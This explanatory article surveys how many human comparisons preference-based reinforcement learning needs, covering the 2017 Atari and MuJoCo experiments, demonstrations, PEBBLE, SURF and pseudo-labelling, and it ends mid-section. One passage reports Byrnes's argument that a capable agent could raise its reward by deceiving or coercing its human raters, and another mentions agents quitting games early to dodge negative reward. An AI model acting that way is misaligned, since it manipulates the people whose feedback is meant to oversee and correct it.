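# How much human feedback would it take to steer a lifelong reinforcement learner?

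## How do human comparisons steer a learner, and how is their cost counted?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent towards a goal that people supply by choosing between samples of the agent's behaviour. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen or the joint angles of a robot, and takes an action. The part of the agent that chooses actions is called its policy. Each step is scored with a number called the reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time.

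A programmer usually writes the reward function. That works when success has a formula, as in a game that keeps score, but works badly for most other tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. It is unclear how to define a well-scrambled egg as a function of the robot's sensors, though most people can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Agents can also exploit a hand-written substitute for the real goal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. The survey traces the idea of inferring the goal from people's choices to two independent papers from 2011, and treats it as one part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the wider family of methods that companies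 use to train chatbots.

### The training loop

People could in principle score every step themselves. But agents of this type need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and nobody can sit through that. Christiano and colleagues therefore put a second neural network, the reward model, between the person and the agent. Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to collect more of whatever reward the reward model currently predicts.
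2. Software cuts short segments out of the recorded behaviour, one to two seconds long in the 2017 experiments, and shows them to a rater in pairs. The rater picks one of the two, or answers "tie" or "can't tell".
3. A supervised learning algorithm refits the reward model to the answers collected so far, and the new predictions go back to the first process.

The agent does not wait for the rater, and Kaufmann and colleagues consider this essential to making the method practical. The reward model predicts rewards even for segments that no one has judged, so those segments still train the policy. All of the saving in human feedback comes from this extrapolation, since a person judges only a small fraction of the behaviour.

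The raters in 2017 were mostly contractors with a short description of each task. Their instructions told them to select the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got there. For BeamRider, a shooting game, hitting enemy ships counted as good and getting shot as very bad. Only the raters' choices reached the agent, not the instructions.

### From choices to rewards

The reward model, written $\hat r$, assigns a number to each observation and action. To connect those numbers with a rater's choices, Christiano and colleagues add them up over each segment and assume that the chance of preferring a segment grows exponentially with its sum:

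$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Here $\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2$ means that the rater prefers segment 1, and $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and action at step $t$. This is the 1952 Bradley-Terry model, which turns pairwise preferences into scores. Elo ratings in chess use the same principle to convert a gap in points into a probability of winning.

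Suppose the predicted rewards sum to 2 for one segment and 1 for the other. Then $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, so the predicted chance that the rater prefers the first is $7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72)$, or about 73 percent. Sums of 102 and 101 would give the same 73 percent, because only the difference matters. A difference of 0 gives 50 percent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 percent. Comparisons between segments of equal length therefore cannot determine the zero point of the reward. The 2017 software normalized the predictions to an average of zero before passing them to the policy.

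Fitting means choosing $\hat r$ to make the recorded answers as probable as possible, by minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$-\sum_i \Big( y_i \ln p_i + (1 - y_i) \ln (1 - p_i) \Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted chance that the rater prefers the first segment of pair $i$. The number $y_i$ records the answer: 1 if the rater chose the first segment, 0 if the rater chose the second, and one half after a tie. "Can't tell" answers drop out. In the example, a rater who picks the 73 percent favourite adds $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$ to the loss, and a rater who picks the other segment adds about 1.31. The surprising answer therefore moves the reward model more. It moves it rather bluntly, though. The loss depends only on the two sums, so a single answer pushes up the predicted reward of every step in the chosen clip by the same amount, and carries no information about which moment won the rater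 over. The model can only work that out from many pairs in which the same kind of moment keeps turning up on the winning side.

Raters also sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that one answer in ten is random. That assumption lowers the 73 percent to about 71 and caps the prediction at 95 percent, however large the difference in reward.

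All of this assumes that some reward function underlies people's choices. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, call this assumption unrealistic and hard to verify, and they construct preferences that no reward function can express. Someone might rank any plan with a chance of disaster below every plan without one, and compare risky plans only by the size of that chance. Two plans with equal chances of disaster then tie, even if one turns out much better when disaster doesn't strike. Expected sums of reward cannot reproduce that tie. This hardly matters for a walking robot or an Atari game, since those tasks come with a reward function, but it could matter a good deal for the goals people would want to give an agent in the open world.

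### Learners with no last step

Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari agents for 50 million steps. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the policy, fell steadily towards zero during training. A lifelong learner, by contrast, keeps learning from new experience, with no final training step. Researchers mostly study such agents under the name continual reinforcement learning. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) gives "lifelong" and "non-stationary" as synonyms.

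The most precise definition comes from *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023), which calls a problem continual if "the best agents never stop learning". Go is not continual, because an agent that has mastered it can stop. The paper defines stopping relative to a set of fixed behaviours, such as every possible setting of a given neural network's weights. It describes an agent as switching between these behaviours as its experience grows. The agent stops learning if it eventually settles on one for good, and is a continual learner if it never does. The same agent can therefore be a continual learner relative to one set of behaviours but not another. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) also adopts this criterion for when an agent stops learning.

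Abel and colleagues illustrate the point with a small grid world that has ten hidden versions, each with its own layout, rewards and best policy. At every step, the world has a one-in-a-thousand chance of switching version, and the agent isn't told when it does. They ran two copies of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will bring. One kept its step size constant and the other shrank it to zero. Averaged over 250 runs, the copy that kept learning earned more reward, which Abel and colleagues call unsurprising. However, the environment in this experiment automatically supplies correct rewards after every switch, and a reward model fitted to human answers has no such source of correct rewards.

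Brain-like AI is one candidate for a learner of this type. Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, uses the term in *Reward Function Design* (2025) for artificial general intelligence that works by techniques similar to the human brain's. Byrnes expects it to be a form of reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. The agent would plan with a learned model of the world, and a second component, the critic, would estimate how good each plan is. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes the view of the brain behind this idea. A learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out nearly useless and learns continuously. A steering subsystem in the hypothalamus and brainstem, mostly fixed by evolution, sends it rewards that make food and warmth feel good and embarrassment feel bad. In an artificial version, programmers would have to supply the steering. In *New version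 of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes describes this as a slot in the source code for a reward function and says no one knows what to put there. A reward model trained on comparisons would at least fit the slot, because it takes in behaviour and returns a number. Raters can also often recognise considerate or callous conduct in a clip without being able to write a formula for it.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes a related proposal for agents that would live in one continuous stream of experience for years. A neural network would compute the reward from measured signals, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, and user feedback would keep correcting that network. Silver and Sutton write that "a small amount of human data" may then guide a large amount of autonomous learning. They do not want raters to judge actions before seeing the consequences,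 because an agent trained that way cannot discover strategies that its raters undervalue. Byrnes replies, in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, that the plan would fail because a capable enough agent could raise its reward by deceiving or coercing the people who supply the feedback. If Byrnes is right, even plentiful comparisons would not make the plan work. There are measurements on the separate question of how small the "small amount" could be.

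### Four ways to state the budget

Papers usually state a feedback budget as a number of comparisons, but they do not all count the same thing. One of the Atari runs in 2017, for example, used 5,500 human answers. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) tests a method in which the teacher scores a whole 300-step episode, against PEBBLE, an established preference-based algorithm in which the teacher compares two 50-step segments. PEBBLE received more than three times as many labels, but three comparisons cover 300 steps, the same as one scored episode, so the amounts of behaviour judged were much closer than the numbers of labels.

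Someone has to pay for the raters' hours. Contractors in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds over an average answer, so several hundred to several thousand comparisons took between half an hour and five hours. The time needed for a given number of comparisons also depends on clip length. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips taught the reward model more per clip but less per frame. Very short clips saved little time because raters needed a moment to understand what they were seeing. Beyond that, the time per answer grew roughly in line with clip length, and they aimed for the shortest clips for which this was true. The hours exclude some preparation, since the instructions asked Atari raters to play the game for five minutes before judging anything.

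A third unit is the share of the agent's experience that people judge. The Atari segments were 25 steps long, so 5,500 pairs cover at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55 percent of a 50-million-step run. This agrees with the "less than 1%" that Christiano and colleagues report. If the same agent played for twice as long with no further questions, the share would halve, but the raters would have saved no time. For a learner that never stops, the answer depends on the unit, because a fixed number of comparisons approaches zero percent of its experience, while a fixed percentage requires a number of comparisons that grows without limit.

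Bits measure the information in the answers. A choice between two options carries one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand, and less otherwise. Allowing "tie" as a third answer raises the maximum to $\log_2 3$, about 1.6 bits. So 5,500 two-way choices hold at most 5,500 bits, which is under 700 bytes, or less than half a page of plain text. Bits are useful mainly for setting a lower bound on the feedback budget. Singling out one reward function among a million candidates takes at least 20 two-way answers, whatever the algorithm, since $2^{20}$ is just over a million. Real budgets are far higher than such bounds, because most questions have a partly predictable answer and some answers are wrong.

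### Scripted teachers

In many experiments in this field, a program answers the comparisons, so the experiments need no rater hours. The program adds up the task's true reward over each segment and picks the segment with the larger sum. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) explain in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based methods, that testing many algorithms on real people would take prohibitively long, whereas a scripted teacher answers instantly. Because the true reward is known, researchers can also score the result exactly. *B-Pref* divides the reward earned by the agent trained on comparisons by the reward earned by an agent trained directly on the true reward, and repeats this with different limits on the number of comparisons. A method that scores close to 1 with few comparisons has high feedback efficiency.

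*Preference Transformer* (2023) warns that scores from scripted teachers can mislead, because people judge by things the task reward leaves out, such as whether a robot in a maze is heading the right way. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) includes its own scripted results for reference only. Even a better script would need a true reward to consult, so a scripted teacher can stand in for people only on tasks where somebody has already written the reward down.

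## How many comparisons did the first Atari and locomotion experiments need?

In their 2017 study, Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons on each of eight simulated robot tasks and 5,500 on each of seven Atari games. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the study as the field's primary reference. The study's counts make a good baseline for a feedback budget because the agents were still acting at random when the raters got the first questions, and learned about the goal only from the raters' answers.

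In the standard versions of the robot tasks, an attempt ends when the robot falls over, so an agent can learn that falling is bad without human feedback. Christiano and colleagues removed those endings and stopped the Atari games from signalling a lost life. They also covered the on-screen score with a black rectangle, since an agent that can read the score hardly needs a human rater.

### Eight robots, 700 comparisons each

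The robot tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In five of them (Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah and Ant), a jointed body has to travel to the right. In two, a cart has to keep one or two poles upright, and in the last, an arm has to hold its tip near a red dot. Each clip lasts 1.5 seconds. At three to five seconds per answer, 700 comparisons take 35 to 58 minutes of work per task.

With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward on all eight tasks. Christiano and colleagues also tested a scripted teacher that gave 350, 700 or 1,400 answers, and with 1,400 the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers guess that the learned reward was easier to learn from because the reward model also assigned reward to behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward.

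The evidence from human feedback is fairly thin. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, while the others are averages of five. One of the authors answered the comparisons for the arm and for Cheetah because time was short. Training on learned rewards was also less stable, even where the average was the same.

### Seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons each

Atari was harder, and the results varied a lot between games.

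| Game | Result against an agent that had the true score |
|---|---|
| BeamRider | Matched it or came close, with 3,300 scripted comparisons |
| Pong | Matched it or came close, with 3,300 scripted comparisons |
| Seaquest | Got near it eventually, but learned more slowly |
| Qbert | Got near it slowly with scripted answers; never beat the first level with human ones |
| Enduro | Did better with human answers, but had trouble learning from scripted ones |
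| Space Invaders | Never matched it, though it often passed the first level |
| Breakout | Never matched it; scored about 20, or 50 with enough comparisons |

Enduro is a driving game in which the player must overtake other cars. An agent that steers at random rarely manages to, so the true score gives it almost nothing to learn from. The raters tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, which was enough for the agent to start learning. On Qbert, Christiano and colleagues suspect that the short clips were confusing. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) were blunter in the announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, writing that the system "failed to work at all" on games like Qbert and Breakout.

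### Goals that nobody had written down

The benchmark tasks all come with a reward function, so they didn't need human raters. Christiano and colleagues therefore also taught three behaviours that had no reward function, and answered the comparisons themselves. Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons. Cheetah learned to run on one leg from 800. Each took under an hour. An Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars instead of overtaking them from roughly 1,300 comparisons, although changes in the background confused it. These behaviours have no true score, so the evidence is a set of videos.

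OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that writing a reward for the backflip by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip. So for this task, answering 900 questions was quicker than programming. The hand-written function is only six lines long, but someone had to find the right terms and weight them. It multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a bonus for height and a few smaller terms.

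### What share of the experience did raters see?

At 15 steps per second of game time, an Atari run of 50 million steps is 926 hours of play, or nearly 39 days without a break. Raters judged 0.55 percent of it, or about 5 hours of footage. On average they answered one question for every ten minutes of play, and more often than that early in training.

Leike and colleagues put the share at around 0.1 percent in their announcement. The Atari numbers don't support a figure that low, because 5,500 pairs would be 0.1 percent of a run only if it lasted 275 million steps.

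The share is higher for the backflip. OpenAI reports about 70 hours of simulated experience, and 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips total 45 minutes, or 1.1 percent of it. The backflip needed about a sixth as many comparisons as an Atari game, but its raters saw twice the share of the agent's experience because the run was much shorter. The Enduro agent that kept level with traffic trained for 4 million frames. If each frame counts as one step, its 1,300 pairs cover up to 1.6 percent of them. The 0.55 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to what another task would need.

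### Adding demonstrations

A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tried to get more out of each hour of human time. They point to two weaknesses of comparisons. A rater conveys only a few hundred bits per hour, and the clips can only show what the agent has already done, so if it never gets anywhere interesting, the raters have nothing useful to choose between.

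Their remedy was to have an expert game tester play first. The tester recorded between three and nine episodes of each game, and training then went as follows:

1. The agent learns to imitate the recorded play.
2. The imitating agent plays, and the rater compares 500 pairs of clips from the result.
3. In some runs, software adds 1,000 more pairs without asking anyone. Each sets one of the agent's clips against a clip from the expert and records the expert's as the better one.
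4. The reward model trains on these pairs, and the agent practises on the recordings again, now with predicted rewards.
5. The agent plays 100,000 steps, the rater compares some new clips, and the reward model trains on all the answers so far. This repeats 500 times.

Ibarz and colleagues used 6,800 comparisons in their full schedule and repeated the experiments with 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. They kept the 25-step clips and 50 million steps of the 2017 experiments, so the full schedule covers at most 0.68 percent of the agent's experience. At their assumed rate of 750 answers per hour, 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours and 1,133 take an hour and a half. The recordings took less time, from 12 minutes for Breakout to 84 minutes for Qbert at 15 steps per second.

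Six of the nine games were the same as in 2017. Space Invaders was dropped for lack of recordings, and Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye were added because agents that explore at random do very badly in them.

Ibarz and colleagues summarise the saving as typically half the human time for the same performance. That average hides large differences between games:

- On Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and the smallest number of comparisons did better than an agent with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Counting the 84 minutes of recorded play, that is about 2.9 hours of human time against 9.1.
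- On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone led to no progress at all, whatever the schedule. On Hero, extra comparisons made no difference until the agent also had demonstrations.
- On BeamRider, Breakout and Pong, demonstrations made no significant difference.
- On Enduro they did harm. The expert averaged only 641 points, while an agent that learned from 6,800 comparisons alone reached about 1,600.

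A fifth of the demonstrations, typically one episode, was enough to improve the results, and half worked about as well as the full set.

A scripted teacher answered the comparisons in most of these runs. When human contractors answered them instead, results were similar in most games, better on BeamRider and clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The worse results came partly from wrong answers, which made up 5 to 10 percent of the total, and partly from contractors preferring something other than a high score. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball because the restart offered an easy hit.

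Ibarz and colleagues also trained the same kind of agent on the true game score. In the table, the agent with the learned reward had demonstrations, 6,800 scripted comparisons and the automatic pairs.

| Game | Score with learned reward | Score with true reward |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
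| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

Most of these gaps are smaller than one might expect, given that the agent in the right-hand column received a reward at every step. The exception is Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine that has to surface for air. The agent never learned to surface, partly because it could outweigh the small penalty for losing a game by shooting enemies for longer. It also failed because comparisons don't show how large the difference between two rewards is. As Ibarz and colleagues point out, comparing rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same answer as comparing 10 and 100, so the reward model did not learn how much more bringing divers to the surface was worth than shooting another fish.

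Some of the failures in 2017 had little to do with the number of comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and compared its scores, when trained without demonstrations, to the 2017 scores. On Breakout, the 2017 agent scored 20 with either 3,300 or 5,500 comparisons, while theirs scored 40 with 3,400 and 100 with 6,800. On Enduro the score rose from 0 to at least 1,400, but on BeamRider it fell from 10,000 to 4,000 or less. Scores were sometimes lower with more comparisons. On Qbert, the new agent scored 7,800 with 3,400 comparisons and 5,800 with 6,800. The 5,500 figure is therefore the number of comparisons one team used with one algorithm, not a general requirement for learning an Atari game, and on some games a better algorithm would have helped more than extra comparisons.

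### Why these tasks were cheap

Each of these tasks had a single goal that never changed. An answer from the first hour of training was still correct at the end, so raters could use later answers to cover new situations without having to correct earlier ones. The goals were also simple. Christiano and colleagues mention that the true reward in every robot task is a polynomial of degree two in the robot's measurements, and that a simpler reward model would have been enough if these had been the only tasks. With 20 measurements, such a polynomial has 231 coefficients, so 700 comparisons does not seem surprisingly few.

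Success or failure was also usually visible within two seconds. A clip of Cheetah shows how fast it is running, and a clip of BeamRider shows whether a ship got hit. The method depends on this more than it may seem to, because the formula for turning choices into rewards only adds up what happens inside the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, object that people also care about where a clip starts and ends. They propose to score a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible play. When actions have predictable results, this is

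$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $V^*(s)$ is the total reward that perfect play would still collect from situation $s$.

Suppose an agent in a maze loses one point per step and starts five steps from the exit, so its best possible total is −5. In one clip it takes two steps towards the exit, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips add up to −2, so the 2017 formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. After the first clip, the agent is three steps from the exit and can still finish with −5, so the clip's regret is 0. After the second, it is seven steps away and can finish with −9 at best, so the regret is 4. Most people would surely pick the first clip. When Knox and colleagues collected real choices in a small grid world, regret predicted them better than the sum of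 rewards did.

The 2017 study largely avoided this problem. Its raters were told to judge only what they saw in the clip, and in most of its tasks the reward arrives almost continuously. Knox and colleagues name chess, go and soccer as cases where the reward stays constant until the end, so nearly every pair of short clips would score the same under the formula. Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye come close to this, with rewards so rare that in a large proportion of pairs neither clip contained one and the scripted teacher could only call a tie.

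Longer clips would show more of the consequences, but they take more effort to judge. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) give the example of self-driving cars, where a person would struggle to compare two hours-long drives. They keep the clips short and assume that raters can estimate how well the agent will do after the clip ends. That seems reasonable for a robot approaching a target, but much less so when a rater watches two seconds of an agent halfway through a month-long project.

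Finally, the worlds were so small that a few thousand clips could show a good part of what happens in them. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, the Atari console has 128 bytes of memory, about enough for one long sentence. A typical game's code takes up two to four kilobytes, and the player has 18 actions to choose from.

This may be what happened on Enduro. *Learning from human preferences*, an independent reproduction published on GitHub, trained an agent to keep level with other cars in a version of the game with a time limit, so that the weather never changed. The first 500 answers took about an hour. By the end, the answers covered nearly every position a car could have on the track, and its author could not tell how much of the success came from generalisation and how much from memorised examples. The difference matters a great deal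 in a larger world, because a reward model that generalises can judge situations nobody has shown it and so needs few answers, while one that memorises needs enough answers to cover every kind of situation the agent will meet.

Leike and colleagues wrote in 2017 that several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips was still too many for real-world problems. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists the amount of feedback first among its challenges and asks whether the amount needed would stay practical on harder tasks. Researchers have since reduced the number of comparisons, but often on the same kind of task. *PAWS* (2026) reports good results with as few as 50 comparisons on simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, and its locomotion tests still use Ant, Cheetah, Hopper and Walker.

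## How much feedback can unlabelled experience save?

In the 2017 experiments, behaviour that raters never judged trained the policy but not the reward model. Most later attempts to save feedback make more use of this unjudged experience. The agent can explore before anyone answers a question and then reuse its old experience, and the reward model can train on clips that nobody has compared. These methods add no information about what people want, so they can only make better use of each answer.

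### Exploring first and reusing old experience

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, trace much of the cost of the 2017 method to two causes. An untrained agent moves at random, so the first clips all look much the same and a rater has little to choose between. The 2017 algorithms were also on-policy, which means that they learn from what the current policy has just done and then discard it. Such algorithms need a great deal of experience, and the need for feedback grows with it. PEBBLE changes both things:

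1. For the first 10,000 steps there are no questions. The agent earns a reward for reaching states unlike the ones in its memory.
2. A teacher compares a batch of clips, and the reward model trains on the answers.
3. Software uses the new reward model to recompute the reward of every step in memory.
4. An off-policy algorithm called SAC (soft actor-critic) updates the policy, drawing on old and new steps alike. After a fixed number of further steps, the process returns to step 2.

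The exploration reward in step 1 is

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert$$

where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th closest state to $s_t$ in the agent's memory. A robot that has so far only lain on its back earns little for lying there again and more for rolling over. By the time the teacher sees the first clips, they show a range of different movements.

Step 3, the relabelling, makes it workable to reuse old experience. Suppose that an early reward model gave a clumsy jump 0.8 per step, and that later answers brought this down to 0.1. Without relabelling, the memory would still hold the 0.8, and the policy would keep learning from this outdated reward. Christiano and colleagues had used on-policy algorithms because these work better with a reward that keeps changing. Relabelling uses computation instead of rater time, though each pass takes longer as the memory grows, which would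 matter for an agent that stores years of experience.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies. Cheetah has to run, and the two-legged Walker and four-legged Quadruped have to walk. A scripted teacher answered the comparisons. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched the scores of SAC trained on the true reward. They also rebuilt the 2017 method around PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm, but even with up to 2,100 comparisons, this version scored lower than PPO trained on the true reward.

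Measuring each method against its own ceiling is sensible, because SAC and PPO perform differently even with a perfect reward. The experiment shows a saving of at least a third, but not the exact ratio, because the older method needed more than 2,100 comparisons and nobody measured how many more. The two methods also used different rules for choosing questions. The older method improved on Walker and Quadruped when Lee and colleagues added the exploration phase to it, so some of the benefit doesn't depend on off-policy learning.

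The teacher judged a larger share of the agent's experience in PEBBLE than in the 2017 Atari runs. On Walker and Cheetah, the teacher answered 140 questions every 20,000 steps, so 1,400 answers took ten sessions and roughly 200,000 steps. Each answer covers two clips of 50 steps, so the teacher judged up to 140,000 steps, or 70 percent of the agent's experience so far, though less if the clips overlapped. In the Atari runs, the share was 0.55 percent. PEBBLE needs few comparisons at least partly because the agent learns the task quickly, and the teacher may see most of what it does while it is learning. A lifelong learner would not get the same benefit from finishing early.

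Robot-arm tasks needed far more feedback. PEBBLE also matched true-reward training on six tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark of arm skills, but it had budgets of 2,500 to 10,000 comparisons on the four easier tasks, such as closing a drawer. The budget was 25,000 for opening a drawer and 50,000 for sweeping an object into a target. At three to five seconds per answer, 50,000 comparisons would take a person 42 to 69 hours. The clips were only 10 steps long, so each answer covered little behaviour. Lee and colleagues also made the tasks harder by randomising where the arm and the goal started.

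To see what each part of the method contributed, Lee and colleagues ran parts of it on Quadruped with 1,400 comparisons. Relabelling improved the result significantly. Adding exploration made the agent learn faster and reach a higher final score. Comparisons of clips many steps long were also more informative than comparisons of single steps, which Lee and colleagues attributed to the extra context.

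### Fifty comparisons for a backflip

Lee and colleagues then answered comparisons themselves, watching one-second clips for at most an hour per behaviour. They used 50 comparisons to teach Hopper to do a backflip, 50 to teach a cart to swing a pole around, and 200 to teach Quadruped to wave a front leg. They could also control details such as which leg it waved. With another 200 comparisons, they taught Walker to walk on both legs. An agent trained on the benchmark's own reward had earned the maximum score while walking on only one leg.

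The backflip results don't establish an eighteenfold saving, even though the 2017 backflip took 900 comparisons and the later one took 50. Lee and colleagues did not run the older method with 50 comparisons, and Christiano and colleagues may have used more than they needed. The clip length and the learning algorithm also changed between the two studies. Both flips were shown only on video, so we can't tell whether they are equally good. In both studies, the raters were researchers who knew exactly what they wanted to see. The locomotion results are much better evidence because they average ten runs and use a true score, and they show a far smaller saving.

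Fifty choices between two options hold at most 50 bits, far too few to describe a backflip joint by joint, so most of the skill must come from the agent's own practice in the simulator. The choices only had to single out the backflip from the other things Hopper could learn to do. Exploration saves feedback partly because it gives the rater better candidates to pick from.

### Letting the reward model answer some questions

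*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) kept PEBBLE's training loop but changed how the reward model learns. Its first addition is the pseudo-label. SURF takes two clips from memory that no one has compared and uses the reward model to predict which one the teacher would choose. If the predicted probability for either clip reaches a threshold, SURF records that clip as the winner and trains on the label as if it came from the teacher. Otherwise, it skips the pair. The threshold was 99 percent on most tasks and 99.9 percent on three of them. Under the formula that turns rewards into choices, a probability of at least 99 percent requires the two clips' reward sums to differ by at least $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$.

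An answer pushes on the gap between two reward sums with a strength of $1 - \hat P$, where $\hat P$ is the probability the model already gave to that answer. A teacher's answer to a toss-up therefore has a strength of 0.5, while a pseudo-label, which is the model's own answer, has a strength of at most 0.01 if it passes the 99 percent threshold. Pseudo-labels need no human feedback, though, so SURF can use many of them. Each training batch has four unjudged pairs for every judged one, before SURF drops the uncertain ones. The pseudo-labels mainly widen the reward gap between clips that the model can already tell apart.

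The second addition is temporal cropping. SURF starts with clips of 60 steps and cuts each to a random stretch of 45 to 55 steps, assuming the teacher's preference would stay the same. Both clips in a pair keep the same length, because a longer clip would collect more reward from its length alone, but they can start at different points. One judged pair can therefore yield 1,441 different training examples. These overlap heavily, so they are far less informative than 1,441 separate answers, but they stop the reward model from memorising one exact pair. SURF also crops the pseudo-labelled pairs, which trains the reward model to judge a clip and its crop alike.

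Park and colleagues gave SURF and PEBBLE the same amount of feedback from a scripted teacher on six Meta-World robot-arm tasks and the three locomotion tasks, with five runs each. SURF did as well as training on the true reward in four of the six arm tasks. The best-known result is from the Window Open task, where, with 400 comparisons, SURF succeeded in nearly every attempt and PEBBLE in about half.

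Park and colleagues add that PEBBLE had needed 2,500 comparisons to match true-reward training on this task, about six times SURF's 400. But those 2,500 comparisons, from the original PEBBLE experiments, used 10-step clips and covered 50,000 steps of behaviour, while SURF's 400 used 60-step clips and covered 48,000. People take longer to judge longer clips, so the saving in human time would be well below sixfold. Giving each method 400 comparisons is a fairer test, and SURF still does clearly better.

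Park and colleagues tested budgets of 50, 100, 200 and 400 comparisons on Walker. SURF did better than PEBBLE at every budget, with the largest gains at 50 and 100. With 100 comparisons on Walker, pseudo-labels and cropping each helped alone and worked best together. The same held on Window Open with 400 comparisons and on a hammering task with 10,000. Multiplying the data by randomly scaling the robot's measurements helped less than cropping, and adding random noise to them made the agent worse. SURF also worked from camera images, and on Walker it came close to true-reward training with 200 comparisons. This matters because an agent in the open world would not receive a list of its joint angles.

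### When cropping and self-labelling teach the wrong reward

Cropping is safe when reward arrives steadily, as it does for a walking robot, but it fails when one moment decides the comparison. Suppose two 60-step clips show a robot pouring water. In clip A, it pours slowly and earns 0.10 per step, for a total of 6.0. In clip B, it pours faster and earns 0.12 per step, but loses 5 points for a spill at step 58, for a total of 2.2. A rater rightly picks A. If both clips are cropped to their first 50 steps, the spill is gone and B leads by 6.0 to 5.0, but A is still labelled as the better clip. At this length, eight of the eleven possible starting points miss the spill. Most of the cropped copies would teach the reward model that slow pouring is better than fast pouring, although the rater picked A because B spilled. A wider cropping range makes this more likely, and even on Walker, Park and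 colleagues found that cropping by up to 20 steps either way did slightly worse than 10.

Pseudo-labels go wrong when the reward model assigns high confidence to a wrong prediction. The confidence threshold doesn't prevent this, because confidence here measures the gap between the two clips' predicted reward sums, not the amount of evidence behind them. A reward model that gives too little reward for surfacing for air, like the one Ibarz and colleagues trained on Seaquest, could easily assign 99 percent probability to a clip full of shooting being better than a clip of the submarine surfacing. A pseudo-label would then entrench the error, and only a new answer from a rater could correct it.

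The SURF experiments hint at this problem even on easy tasks. Performance dropped when Park and colleagues lowered the threshold to 95 percent, and dropped slightly when they raised the number of unjudged pairs per judged pair from four to seven.

Later methods try to catch the bad labels. *LEASE* (2024) accepts a pseudo-label only if the prediction is confident and its estimated uncertainty is low. *PerSPL* (2026) discards all pseudo-labels after each round of training, restarts the reward model from random weights and calibrates its confidence on real answers only. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) infers the labels by optimal transport, a technique for matching one set of data to another, instead of using the reward model's own predictions. These precautions are reasonable, but all three methods still extrapolate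 from the answers that raters have given, so they will not reveal that spills are bad if no rater has ever judged anything like a spill.

### Assuming the answer

Two other methods skip the prediction and simply assume how good the unjudged experience is. They make opposite assumptions, and both report gains.

Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the unlabelled experience is bad. Their method, SDP, records 50,000 steps of an agent acting at random and labels every step with the lowest possible reward, which is zero in these tasks. The reward model trains on those labels before the teacher gives any feedback. The agent then practises for a while so that the first clips the teacher sees show something other than random actions.

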